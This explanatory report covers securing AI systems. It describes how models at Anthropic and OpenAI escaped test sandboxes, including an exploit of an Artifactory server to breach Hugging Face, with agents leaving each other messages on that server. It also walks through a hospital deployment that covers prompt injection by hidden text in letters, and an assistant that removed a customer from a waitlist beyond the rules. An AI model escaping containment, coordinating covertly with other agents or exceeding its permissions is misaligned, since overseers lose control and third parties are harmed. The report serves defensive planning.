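Finding the cases afterwards took far more effort than checking the connection would have. Before a test starts, a program inside the sandbox can check in a few seconds by trying to open an outside address. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases. It then found that this search had missed some runs with internet access, including the earliest case, from January 2026. Anthropic reported in September that it next scanned about 481 million records of model activity and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of a connection. The wider search found nothing else as serious.

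Anthropic also faulted the models for misreading or ignoring evidence that their surroundings were real. But it believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and changed the rules before restarting them. It now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default. The sandbox may connect only to the model's API, the API keys stay outside the sandbox, and someone must verify the configuration before every evaluation. Partners should also ask the model to try to escape under close supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. Testers who need live internet access for a realistic exercise must work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

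Prompts should now give the boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of stating that there is no access. If the network is connected by mistake, the instruction still makes sense, but a false statement that there is no access may convince the model that a real company is part of the exercise. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes. A monitoring program now watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

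### OpenAI's one permitted connection

In OpenAI's July 2026 failure, by contrast, the sandbox had no open internet connection. Models could install software only through an internal server running Artifactory, a program that fetched packages from the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get online. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models.

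The same server, Artifactory, also let OpenAI's AI agents communicate with each other, though most were meant to work separately. They could all write to it, and they used it to leave each other messages. An agent that found a way out could then tell the rest.

A check before the test would not have found the flaw. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and the allowed connection was the one its engineers had intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes warnings that appeared before the breach. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant it was. They rebuilt the server, and by 8 July the agents were online again. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause, nearly eight weeks after the first unintended connection.

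OpenAI has since built network controls meant to stop an attacker who takes over one program or supporting service from reaching the internet or another internal network. It is also moving untrusted code into more isolated sandboxes and continuously using its own models to attack the boundaries. New monitors read the reasoning of models that use tools during certain kinds of training and testing. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are now expected to pause the activity.

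OpenAI paused some training while it made these changes, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

Anthropic's new rules also leave one connection open, to the model's API, so the software on that route needs as much scrutiny as Artifactory did. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the two OpenAI models compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off and extra starting access, and they faced no active defenders. Even so, a network designer can no longer assume that a flaw is safe because a human attacker would take months to find it.

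The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that robust containment will probably take years to build and that more models will escape in the meantime unless companies slow AI development. Thiergart said in *Security* that no design could indefinitely contain an AI much more capable than people. She still wanted strong containment, because it could give researchers time to find something better.

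## How does an ordinary company put these controls together?

Few organisations will ever have to contain a frontier model, but far more will download a free model, adapt it to their own records and connect it to their existing systems. The hospital group in this section and its figures are invented, but a real group would face the same decisions.

The group starts with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and trains a small adapter on 200,000 old patient letters. Its 2,000 staff use the adapted model to summarise records and draft letters. Before the model answers, a search program finds relevant passages in a store of 500,000 documents. The group also runs an AI agent that reads incoming referral letters, drafts replies and suggests appointments.

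### Ranking the assets

The document store matters most because it holds every patient's current letters, and the model bases its answers on them. Someone with access can expose patients by reading the letters or mislead doctors by changing them. The agent's credentials come next, because whoever holds them can open whatever the agent can.

The training letters are older, and the hospital can mask the names in them, but they still describe real people's illnesses. The adapter ranks below them. A thief who copies it gets a model that writes like the hospital, which is worth little, but the thief may also be able to extract fragments of the letters from it. At 100 megabytes, the adapter is too small for an egress limit to protect.

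The base weights come last because they are public. The hospital must still check that its copy is genuine, since a downloaded model can contain malicious code. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the NSA and six other agencies, advises organisations to inspect imported models in a secure development zone before using them.

### Keeping secrets out of the weights

A psychiatrist may read records that a ward clerk may not. The model's weights can't enforce that difference because everyone queries the same ones. In *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3*, published by the security training company SANS, Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) warn that access rules inside a model are error-prone and often easy to bypass. They recommend putting the rules in the system that searches the records.

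When a clerk asks a question, the search program looks only through the documents she is allowed to open and passes the best matches to the model with her question. Even if she gets the model to ignore its instructions, it can't reveal psychiatric notes she isn't allowed to open, because it never received them.

This works only if the secrets are in the store and not in the adapter, so the hospital masks patient details in the letters before training. The adapter then learns the hospital's writing style, and the store supplies the facts about patients.

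### Who can do what

| Asset | Who or what can read it | Who or what can change it | Who or what can run or use it | Who administers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document store | Staff, within their existing access to records; the agent, one patient at a time | Staff who write letters, through the records system | The search program | Records team |
| Agent's credentials | The server that runs the agent's tools, until the task ends | Nobody; a credential service issues new ones | The tool server | Security team |
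| Training letters | The training program; two data engineers, with names masked | The masking program | The training program | Records team |
| Adapter | The model server | The training program, after two people approve the release | All staff, through the gateway | Two platform engineers |
| Base weights | Anyone | Nobody, after installation | All staff, through the gateway | Two platform engineers |

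The access in the last column is the hardest to restrict, because someone who administers a server can usually read what is on it. NSA and its partners recommend in their deployment guidance that administrators work from dedicated, locked-down computers and log in with more than a password.

The agencies also want two-person control over access to weights. For this hospital, it makes sense to require two people to install a model, because a tampered one could give bad advice to everyone at once. Requiring two people to read the weights would be pointless, since the model is public.

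### Setting the query limits

Abugharbia and colleagues recommend rate limits but suggest no numbers, so the hospital has to work out its own. Suppose that in a month-long trial, 1,200 staff each ask the model 20 questions on a typical weekday, and a fifth of the questions arrive in the busiest hour.

1,200 × 20 = 24,000 requests a day

24,000 × 0.2 ÷ 60 = 80 requests a minute at the peak

The hospital triples the peak to allow for a bad winter day and sets a limit of 240 requests a minute for the whole service.

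Each person also needs a request limit. The busiest user in the trial asked 70 questions in a day and never more than six in a minute. The hospital gives everyone a token bucket that holds ten permits and refills at two a minute, plus a cap of 150 requests a day.

These limits greatly slow down a thief who steals the login of somebody with access to every document. If each question brings back five new documents, copying all 500,000 takes 100,000 questions. That takes about seven hours at 240 questions a minute, but 667 days at 150 a day. Only the access list can protect records that the thief can find with one question, such as those of a celebrity patient.

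If the agent handles 300 referrals a day and queries the model 25 times for each, it makes 7,500 requests a day, so a personal allowance of 150 would stop it after six referrals. Its peak, calculated in the same way, is 25 requests a minute, and the hospital gives it a separate limit of 75 a minute. The hospital also stops any task after 60 requests, in case the agent gets stuck in a loop. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, part of a guide for organisations that build or use AI systems, recommends giving every application its own API token, which makes separate limits like these possible.

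### The permitted connections

The hospital puts each part of the system in its own network segment and allows only a short list of connections between segments.

| From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Staff devices | Gateway | Questions and answers |
| Gateway | Model server | The question and the passages found for it |
| Gateway | Document search | Searches on behalf of the person asking |
| Agent's tool server | Gateway | Collecting tasks, querying the model, searching one patient's letters |
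| Agent's tool server | Booking system | Looking up free appointments, leaving a draft for a clerk |
| Records system | Document store | New and corrected letters |
| Document store | Training machines | A masked copy, only before a training run |
| Training machines | Model server | An approved adapter |

Every segment can also add entries to a central log but can't change or delete them. Administrators connect through a separate route, using dedicated computers. The model server has no connection to the document store because the gateway brings it the passages it needs. None of the AI servers can reach the internet.

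A recent flaw in Ollama, a free program for running open models, shows why these restrictions matter. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances*, an attacker could use three requests, without logging in, to make the program send the contents of its memory to the attacker's server. Ollama's developers have fixed the flaw. On the hospital's network, an outsider couldn't have sent the requests to an unpatched server, and the server couldn't have sent the data out.

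### Why the agent is the hardest part

The agent reads text from strangers, which exposes it to an attack known as prompt injection. For example, a referral letter might contain an instruction, in white type, to gather other patients' letters and include them in the reply. A clerk wouldn't see that line, but a language model receives its instructions and the letter as one stream of text, so it may treat the line as an order.

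The damage depends on whose permissions the agent uses. If it has its own account, that account needs access to every clinic's patient records, so a clerk who can't open cancer records could ask the agent to summarise them. Security engineers call a program that someone misuses this way a confused deputy.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted agent.

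If the agent runs with the user's permissions instead, the clerk can't use it to see more than she could see herself. But a consultant may have access to thousands of records, and a hidden instruction could then make the agent use all of that access.

The hospital can avoid both problems by giving the agent only the permissions that the user and the task have in common.

1. A clerk chooses a type of task, such as "draft a reply to this referral", and a patient.
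2. A credential service checks that the clerk may see that patient's records and looks up what this type of task needs.
3. The service issues a credential that can read that patient's letters for ten minutes.
4. The tool server holds the credential and checks every request from the agent. It refuses a request for a different patient and removes details that the task doesn't need, such as a home address.
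5. The credential expires when the task ends, or after ten minutes if the agent hasn't finished.

In the hospital's system, the service sets the agent's permissions before the agent reads the letter, and the agent never chooses them. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that older systems trusted a program to hold its own credentials and pass on only part of its authority. That trust isn't justified for a language model, because hostile text can change the actions it attempts.

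If the clerk could type any request she liked, software would have to infer what access each one needed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that such requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated one may include more than the user intended. A fixed menu of tasks avoids these problems but makes the agent less flexible.

The credential also can't stop the agent from obeying a hidden instruction to do something the credential allows. The agent might leave an allergy out of the draft or recommend the wrong clinic. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) therefore treats least privilege as necessary but recommends combining it with defences that separate instructions from data. The credential does limit the harm from a malicious letter to one patient's records. A malicious line in a template that the agent reads for every referral would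 be worse, because it could affect 300 patients a day. The hospital should restrict who can edit those templates as strictly as it restricts who can install a model.

### Read-only tools

All the agent's tools are read-only except the one that leaves drafts for clerks. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a similar role called "DataReader", which can't write data or send messages even if the agent's plan includes those steps.

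The hospital can more easily leave out the more powerful tools than rely on telling the agent to use them sparingly, which agents are poor at. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines whether telling agents to prefer the least powerful tool helps, and also proposes training them to treat extra privileges as a last resort.

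Asking a person to approve each step is also a weak check, as Anthropic concluded about Claude Code. Users of one company's coding agent approved 93% of its requests, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, though most of those requests may have been harmless. If the hospital's agent asked for approval at each of ten steps per draft, staff would get 3,000 requests a day. If staff approved only the finished drafts, they would make 300 decisions a day, each about a letter that a clerk can read and judge.

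### What the agent can no longer do

These limits rule out some of the most useful jobs. The agent can't find every patient who takes a recalled drug, because it can access only one patient's data at a time. It can't move 30 appointments when a doctor is ill, because it can't change the booking system. It can't work through the night unless somebody is there to approve its drafts. The hospital could run the drug search as a separate task that returns only a list of patient numbers to a pharmacist, but each such exception needs its own permissions and checks.

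An incident in Australia shows why the hospital might not want the agent to change bookings. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a news report from August about an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it couldn't reverse the removal. The report describes no attacker or hidden instruction. At a hospital, the same behaviour could make a patient lose their place in the queue for an operation.

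The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would keep this agent away from patient letters. Abugharbia and colleagues, however, argue that a security team can't realistically forbid AI, because staff will find ways round the ban, and that insisting on one is the bigger risk.

The hospital could begin with an agent that books meeting rooms and answers questions about hospital policy. After some months without trouble, the hospital might let the agent read letters under the limits above. The agencies also recommend expanding an agent's access in stages, but letting it read patient letters would still go beyond their advice.

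### What the guides ask for

The main guides agree on most of the basics, including strong logins, least privilege, separate network segments and monitoring. They differ in their intended readers and in what they add to these basics.

| Guide | Whom it suits | What it adds for the hospital | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's baseline controls | Organisations that build, adapt or use AI systems | A separate token for each application; limits on which internal services the model can reach | Advice |
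| SANS guidelines, by Abugharbia and colleagues | Companies adopting AI | Access lists in the search system; as few tools as possible for each agent | Advice |
| Deployment guidance from NSA and partners | Organisations that run somebody else's model on their own machines or in a private cloud | Two-person control and isolated storage for weights; a way to cut off all incoming connections in an emergency | Advice |
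| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Organisations that manage cybersecurity risks from AI | A way to add AI to an existing security programme | Voluntary; preliminary draft |
| NIST's control overlays | Organisations that want detailed controls | Planned volumes on adapting language models and on agents | Optional; in development |

The hospital must follow the law on patient data whether or not it uses AI, but none of these guides is binding on it. NSA (2024) wrote its deployment guidance mainly for the owners of national security systems and for defence contractors, and tells readers to adapt the measures to their own situation. Health-ISAC's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a notice from a body that shares security warnings among health organisations, only advised members who use AI to get familiar with the NSA guidance.

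That guidance treats weights as the essence of an AI system, so a hospital that followed it literally might spend too much guarding a public model. It also doesn't apply to organisations that use a model somebody else runs. If the hospital used Claude through an API, it would have no weights to protect, but it would still have to secure the document store and the agent.

NIST's newest and least finished work is its Cyber AI Profile, which adds AI to the Cybersecurity Framework that many organisations already use to plan their security. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 (Inside Privacy, *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*) and held working sessions on it in April and May 2026. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still lists the comments as under review. (US agencies now have to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead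 of AI.) KPMG (2026) points out that regulators could use even a voluntary profile as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care.

The control overlays should eventually give the hospital more specific instructions, but NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) lists the volume on agents last in its planned order of publication. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a separate draft that classifies attacks on AI agents and ways to reduce the harm, with comments open until 18 December. The draft gives security teams a shared vocabulary but doesn't list required controls.

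### How many model servers are open to anyone?

Internet scans suggest that many people who run their own models skip basic controls. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, while about 23,000 kept reappearing and produced most of the activity.

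Nearly half of the servers advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or call other programs. Some also appeared to be connected to document stores. If such a server has no login, an outsider may be able to get the model to summarise a confidential document.

A server that responds to a scan won't necessarily run a model for someone who hasn't logged in. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) tested 384 Ollama services without logging in, and about 57% generated text and 75% listed their models. Censys' *Ollama Drama* sent two short questions to 10,600 servers, and about 1,500 (14%) answered at least one. The two tests used different samples and methods, so the gap doesn't show that security improved or got worse.

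Many of the servers these scans count may belong to hobbyists. SentinelLABS traced 56% to the networks of telecom companies, which include home internet providers, and couldn't classify the network for nearly a fifth. Scans also miss any server behind a working firewall. They therefore show that tens of thousands of servers are carelessly set up, but not what share of companies protect their models properly. A company can easily check its own servers by trying to reach them from an outside connection without logging in.

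## What do these controls cost in development speed?

The hospital's controls stop its agent from doing some useful jobs. At a laboratory competing to release the next model, similar controls also slow down the people who build it. Engineers wait for approvals, researchers hear less about each other's work, and the laboratory has to move staff and computers to security. Some employees get round the rules, so a control can slow development without providing the intended protection.

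No frontier laboratory appears to have published a measurement of how much its security controls slow its work. The available evidence is expert opinion, the laboratories' own accounts and research on other businesses.

The experts RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Their estimates of what these measures would cost varied widely, as did their views on whether a laboratory needed them. RAND expected SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it. At SL4, a laboratory has to reduce the amount of code that attackers can reach until its staff can check all of it, often by hand.

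### Waiting for an answer

All three controls can make people wait. With an egress limit of 10 megabits per second, a researcher needs 11 hours to copy 50 gigabytes of results out of a protected cluster. Testing a model on a million questions takes nearly 17 hours under an internal quota of 1,000 requests a minute. Isolation adds a delay whenever somebody needs a connection that isn't already allowed, because another person has to approve it. That delay is harder to plan for than a slow transfer, since it depends on when the approver is free.

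Approval delays add up. Suppose a laboratory has 300 engineers and researchers who each request access four times a week, and approvers take 45 minutes on average to answer. Of the 1,200 weekly requests, 1,080 delay only the person who asked, and 120 delay a team of five.

(1,080 × 1 + 120 × 5) × 0.75 hours = 1,260 hours a week

That is the working time of about 31 people, or a tenth of the staff. The actual loss would be smaller, because most people have other work to do while they wait. But the approvers would spend another 100 hours a week reviewing requests if each one took them five minutes.

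Suppose that 960 of the requests are routine, such as reading a log or restarting a failed job, and none of them delays a team. The laboratory could approve these routine requests in advance for everyone whose work involves them.

| Rule | Requests a person must answer | Hours waited each week | Equivalent in full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves everything, in 45 minutes | 1,200 | 1,260 | 31.5 |
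| Routine access approved in advance, the rest in 45 minutes | 240 | 540 | 13.5 |
| Routine access approved in advance, the rest in 15 minutes | 240 | 180 | 4.5 |

Approving routine access in advance removes 80% of the requests but only 57% of the waiting, because a person must still review the requests that hold up whole teams. Answering those requests faster shortens the wait a lot. With only a fifth as many requests to read, approvers should be able to answer faster, and they can also review each one more carefully.

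Sending requests to a group may help too. In *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026), a study of code review at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, developers said that group requests usually spread the load, whereas requests to individuals would overload the same few experts and keep newer colleagues from learning. The study did not cover requests for access to secrets, where every extra approver is also another person an attacker could bribe or deceive.

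Slow approvals can also leave machines idle. If 10,000 chips sit unused for 45 minutes until someone approves the next stage of a training run, the laboratory loses 7,500 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is $15,000, which would pay for an approver to be on call.

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its stricter code review improved security "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". Claude helped by reviewing routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Anthropic gave no before-and-after figures, and its statement covers only code changes, not requests for weights or limits on outgoing data.

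A laboratory could measure its approval delays fairly easily, because a system that handles access requests can record when each one arrives and when somebody answers. Those records would not include the experiments that people never start because asking for access is too much trouble.

### Staff and equipment

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, within the 5% to 10% it had expected to need. The 5.2% doesn't include the time other employees spend on logins, reviews and requests. In the made-up laboratory, waiting alone takes up twice that share of working time until routine requests are approved in advance.

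In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI needed far more people than their security teams had. Anthropic decided in April that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It reported in August that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not estimate how long the effort delayed its products or research.

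OpenAI made a similar move in August 2026. One source told Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that a senior executive had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports the company's own account, that 25% of its product engineers joined a sprint to find and fix weaknesses. The two accounts probably describe the same effort, but a sprint takes much less of an engineer's time than a lasting reassignment.

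OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal "code red" that involved more than 250 people and covered over 100 service areas. It took precedence over everything except critical business operations. Without knowing how long people worked on it, outsiders can't estimate how much it slowed development.

Security also uses computing power. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the system that monitors models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this monitoring requires additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. Researchers measured a much smaller effect for confidential computing, a slowdown of 4 to 8%.

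The most visible delay was OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued after the pause, as did other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The full delay was longer than two weeks. In mid-August, many tasks involving the new Astra model were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, so stricter isolation had delayed that work too.

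Part of the delay came from having isolated the models too weakly, so isolation itself doesn't account for all of it. If OpenAI had built the stronger environments earlier, it would still have had to do the engineering, but it might have avoided an emergency pause.

### Ideas that people don't share

Restricting who can read research can also slow development, but the effect is harder to measure than a 45-minute wait for approval, which an approval system can record. A laboratory with 300 researchers has 44,850 possible pairs of colleagues. If it divides them into ten compartments of 30, only 4,350 pairs, less than a tenth, can still discuss their work freely. Most of the other pairs would never have had a useful conversation, but nobody can tell in advance which ones would, and there is no record afterwards of the ideas they missed.

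Restrictions may also make it harder to hire. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported that comparatively open research practices at OpenAI and Anthropic help them recruit and encourage creative work. Researchers may prefer a laboratory where they can see what their colleagues are doing. The effect would be weaker if every laboratory introduced the same restrictions.

### When people work around the rules

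Employees put up with only so much inconvenience. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees' decisions depended heavily on the personal burdens and benefits of complying, and they complied up to a point, after which their compliance declined. Beautement and colleagues therefore recommended treating employees' patience as a limited budget and using it for the rules that matter most.

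In the made-up laboratory, each employee's requests wait a total of three hours a week. If most of that wait is for access to ordinary logs, people may have little patience left for the rules that protect the weights. An engineer who has to ask every time she reads a log might save a copy on her laptop. The company couldn't monitor that copy or take it back, so the rule would have made the log less secure.

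*Comply or die is dead* analysed interviews with 126 employees about why they broke their organisations' security policies, and pointed to the conflict they saw between security and productive work. The study predates today's large language models, and interviews can explain why people break rules but not how often. Staff at AI laboratories may be more or less likely to break such rules. They have more reason to take espionage seriously, but they are also under great pressure to work fast and are unusually able to build workarounds.

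In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a book on building secure systems, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google warn that people without an adequate place to test their software will test it on the live service and circumvent the controls. They acknowledge that a proper test environment isn't cheap. A laboratory that bans experiments on its production servers therefore has to pay for somewhere else to run them.

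Companies also grant official exceptions, which are safer than secret workarounds because the security team knows about them. Google records its exceptions in a risk register, with a business reason for each. Anthropic had some exceptions to its ASL-3 controls and planned to keep better track of whether staff resolved them on time. But a long list of exceptions to a control may mean that it doesn't suit the work.

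### Can a company afford to slow down?

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, thinks competition is too intense for AI companies' leaders to slow down. In a post on X, he wrote that they "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from the country's greatest adversaries. If he is right, a laboratory that slows down alone helps a less careful rival. AsiaOne reports that added security could also complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

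OpenAI disagrees with this picture of its priorities. Its spokesperson called the company one of the most targeted organisations in the world and said it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also describes heavy investment in *The Defender's Window*. He lists least privilege and network isolation among the company's priorities, and says it is designing systems in which several independent controls would have to fail before a catastrophe could happen.

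OpenAI's actions are better evidence than either statement. It held back its largest training run, so DePue's claim is too strong if he means that leaders never give up speed. But it did so only after its models had broken into another company, and years after employees first raised concerns. Anthropic's effort is a better counterexample because it began in April, about three months before the company discovered that its own models had broken into outside systems, and took priority over research where necessary.

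Speed is also worth less if somebody steals the result, because the thief gets the benefit of all the work at once. Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and strict controls slow its work by 5%, or 2.6 weeks a year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead of 26 weeks, the controls are worthwhile when they cut the yearly chance of theft by more than

2.6 ÷ 26 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

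With a lead of a year, the threshold falls to five points.

This calculation probably overstates the laboratory's loss from a theft, because the thief gets only one model and needs enough chips to run it, while the owner keeps improving the next one. But it leaves out the harm to everyone else if a criminal or hostile state runs the model without safeguards. RAND points out that one company's security decisions can have consequences far beyond the company. A laboratory that considers only its own lead may therefore choose weaker controls than the public would want. Nobody outside the laboratories has reliable figures for the chance of theft or for how much the controls reduce it, so the calculation can't settle the argument.

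An agreement between companies could weaken the competitive pressure that DePue describes. If every leading laboratory had to accept the same delay, none would fall behind the others, although a laboratory outside the agreement could still gain on them. Anthropic said in August that the world would benefit if the industry adopted, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace. It was referring to AI development in general, but the same reasoning applies to time spent on security.

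### Making the controls cheaper

Barrett and colleagues recommend protecting some data more strictly than the rest. Their example sorts a company's data into three classes. Any employee can read the lowest class, only groups with a business reason can read the middle one, and nobody has permanent access to the highest. A laboratory could put ordinary test scores in the lowest class, unreleased research in the middle and weights in the highest. Changing data often needs tighter control than reading it. Barrett and colleagues rate access to the underlying infrastructure as high risk in every class, so the people who run the servers would still face strict rules.

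Google limits access to the services it runs for customers and for its own use, according to documentation it updated in June 2026. An engineer investigating a fault usually works through a safe proxy, a program that can run only a fixed set of commands for her. Harmless commands, such as listing a service's memory use, can run immediately, but a second person has to approve commands that delete data or shut the service down.

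When the proxy can't do what an engineer needs, she can ask for temporary membership of the group that controls the service. Her request needs a reason and a colleague's approval, and the membership typically lasts less than a day. One approval can therefore cover an afternoon's work, which saves time but also lets an intruder who takes over her account use the access until it expires. For its most sensitive services, Google reviews every use of this access and tries to add safer tools so that engineers won't need it for the same task again.

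Some of Google's engineers resisted the proxies because they wanted to connect directly. To reduce the friction, Google made sure they had emergency access, known as "breakglass", which bypasses the usual permission checks. Barrett and colleagues warn that breakglass can become an everyday habit, and that the audits meant to check it can become a formality. For its most critical services, Google requires a second person's approval even in an emergency. The only exception is when everyone is locked out, and Google keeps the keys for that case offline in tamper-resistant hardware.

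Google accepts that some crashes will be harder to investigate. It stops certain programs from saving a copy of their memory when they crash, because the copy could contain powerful secret keys. Its production software normally has to come from code that a colleague has reviewed, but Google acknowledges that this rule might slow down new projects and experiments that use no sensitive data, and it exempts some programs. It also tries to keep its critical programs on separate machines from less secure ones. A laboratory could similarly give researchers who train small models on public data their own machines, with no route to the weights or private records. Those researchers could then work with few approvals, so isolation can speed up development as well as slow it down.

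Safe defaults take even less effort. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) argues that people are much more likely to act securely when the secure option is the default and the insecure one takes more time or effort. Microsoft's researchers might not have published their over-broad link if the company's storage service had created read-only links to single files by default.

Software can also do some of the checking. Google asks employees to attach a reference, such as a customer's case number, when they open sensitive records. A program can then check that the records belong to that customer, which would be much harder if employees typed a reason in free text.

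AI can handle less predictable work. At OpenAI, AI sorts almost all initial security alerts before they reach an analyst, while people make the high-impact decisions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. During OpenAI's security sprint, AI agents wrote the fixes and marked 37% of the reported flaws as duplicates, which saved people from investigating the same flaw twice. OpenAI had to undo only 0.53% of the fixes.

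Those results come from a task where a test can show whether a fix works, but no test can show whether an employee has a good reason to copy the weights. An attacker can also try to fool an automated approver as often as the system allows, and gets access immediately if one attempt succeeds. It is therefore safer to automate approval of requests for logs and test results than of requests for the weights, which are also rare enough for people to handle.
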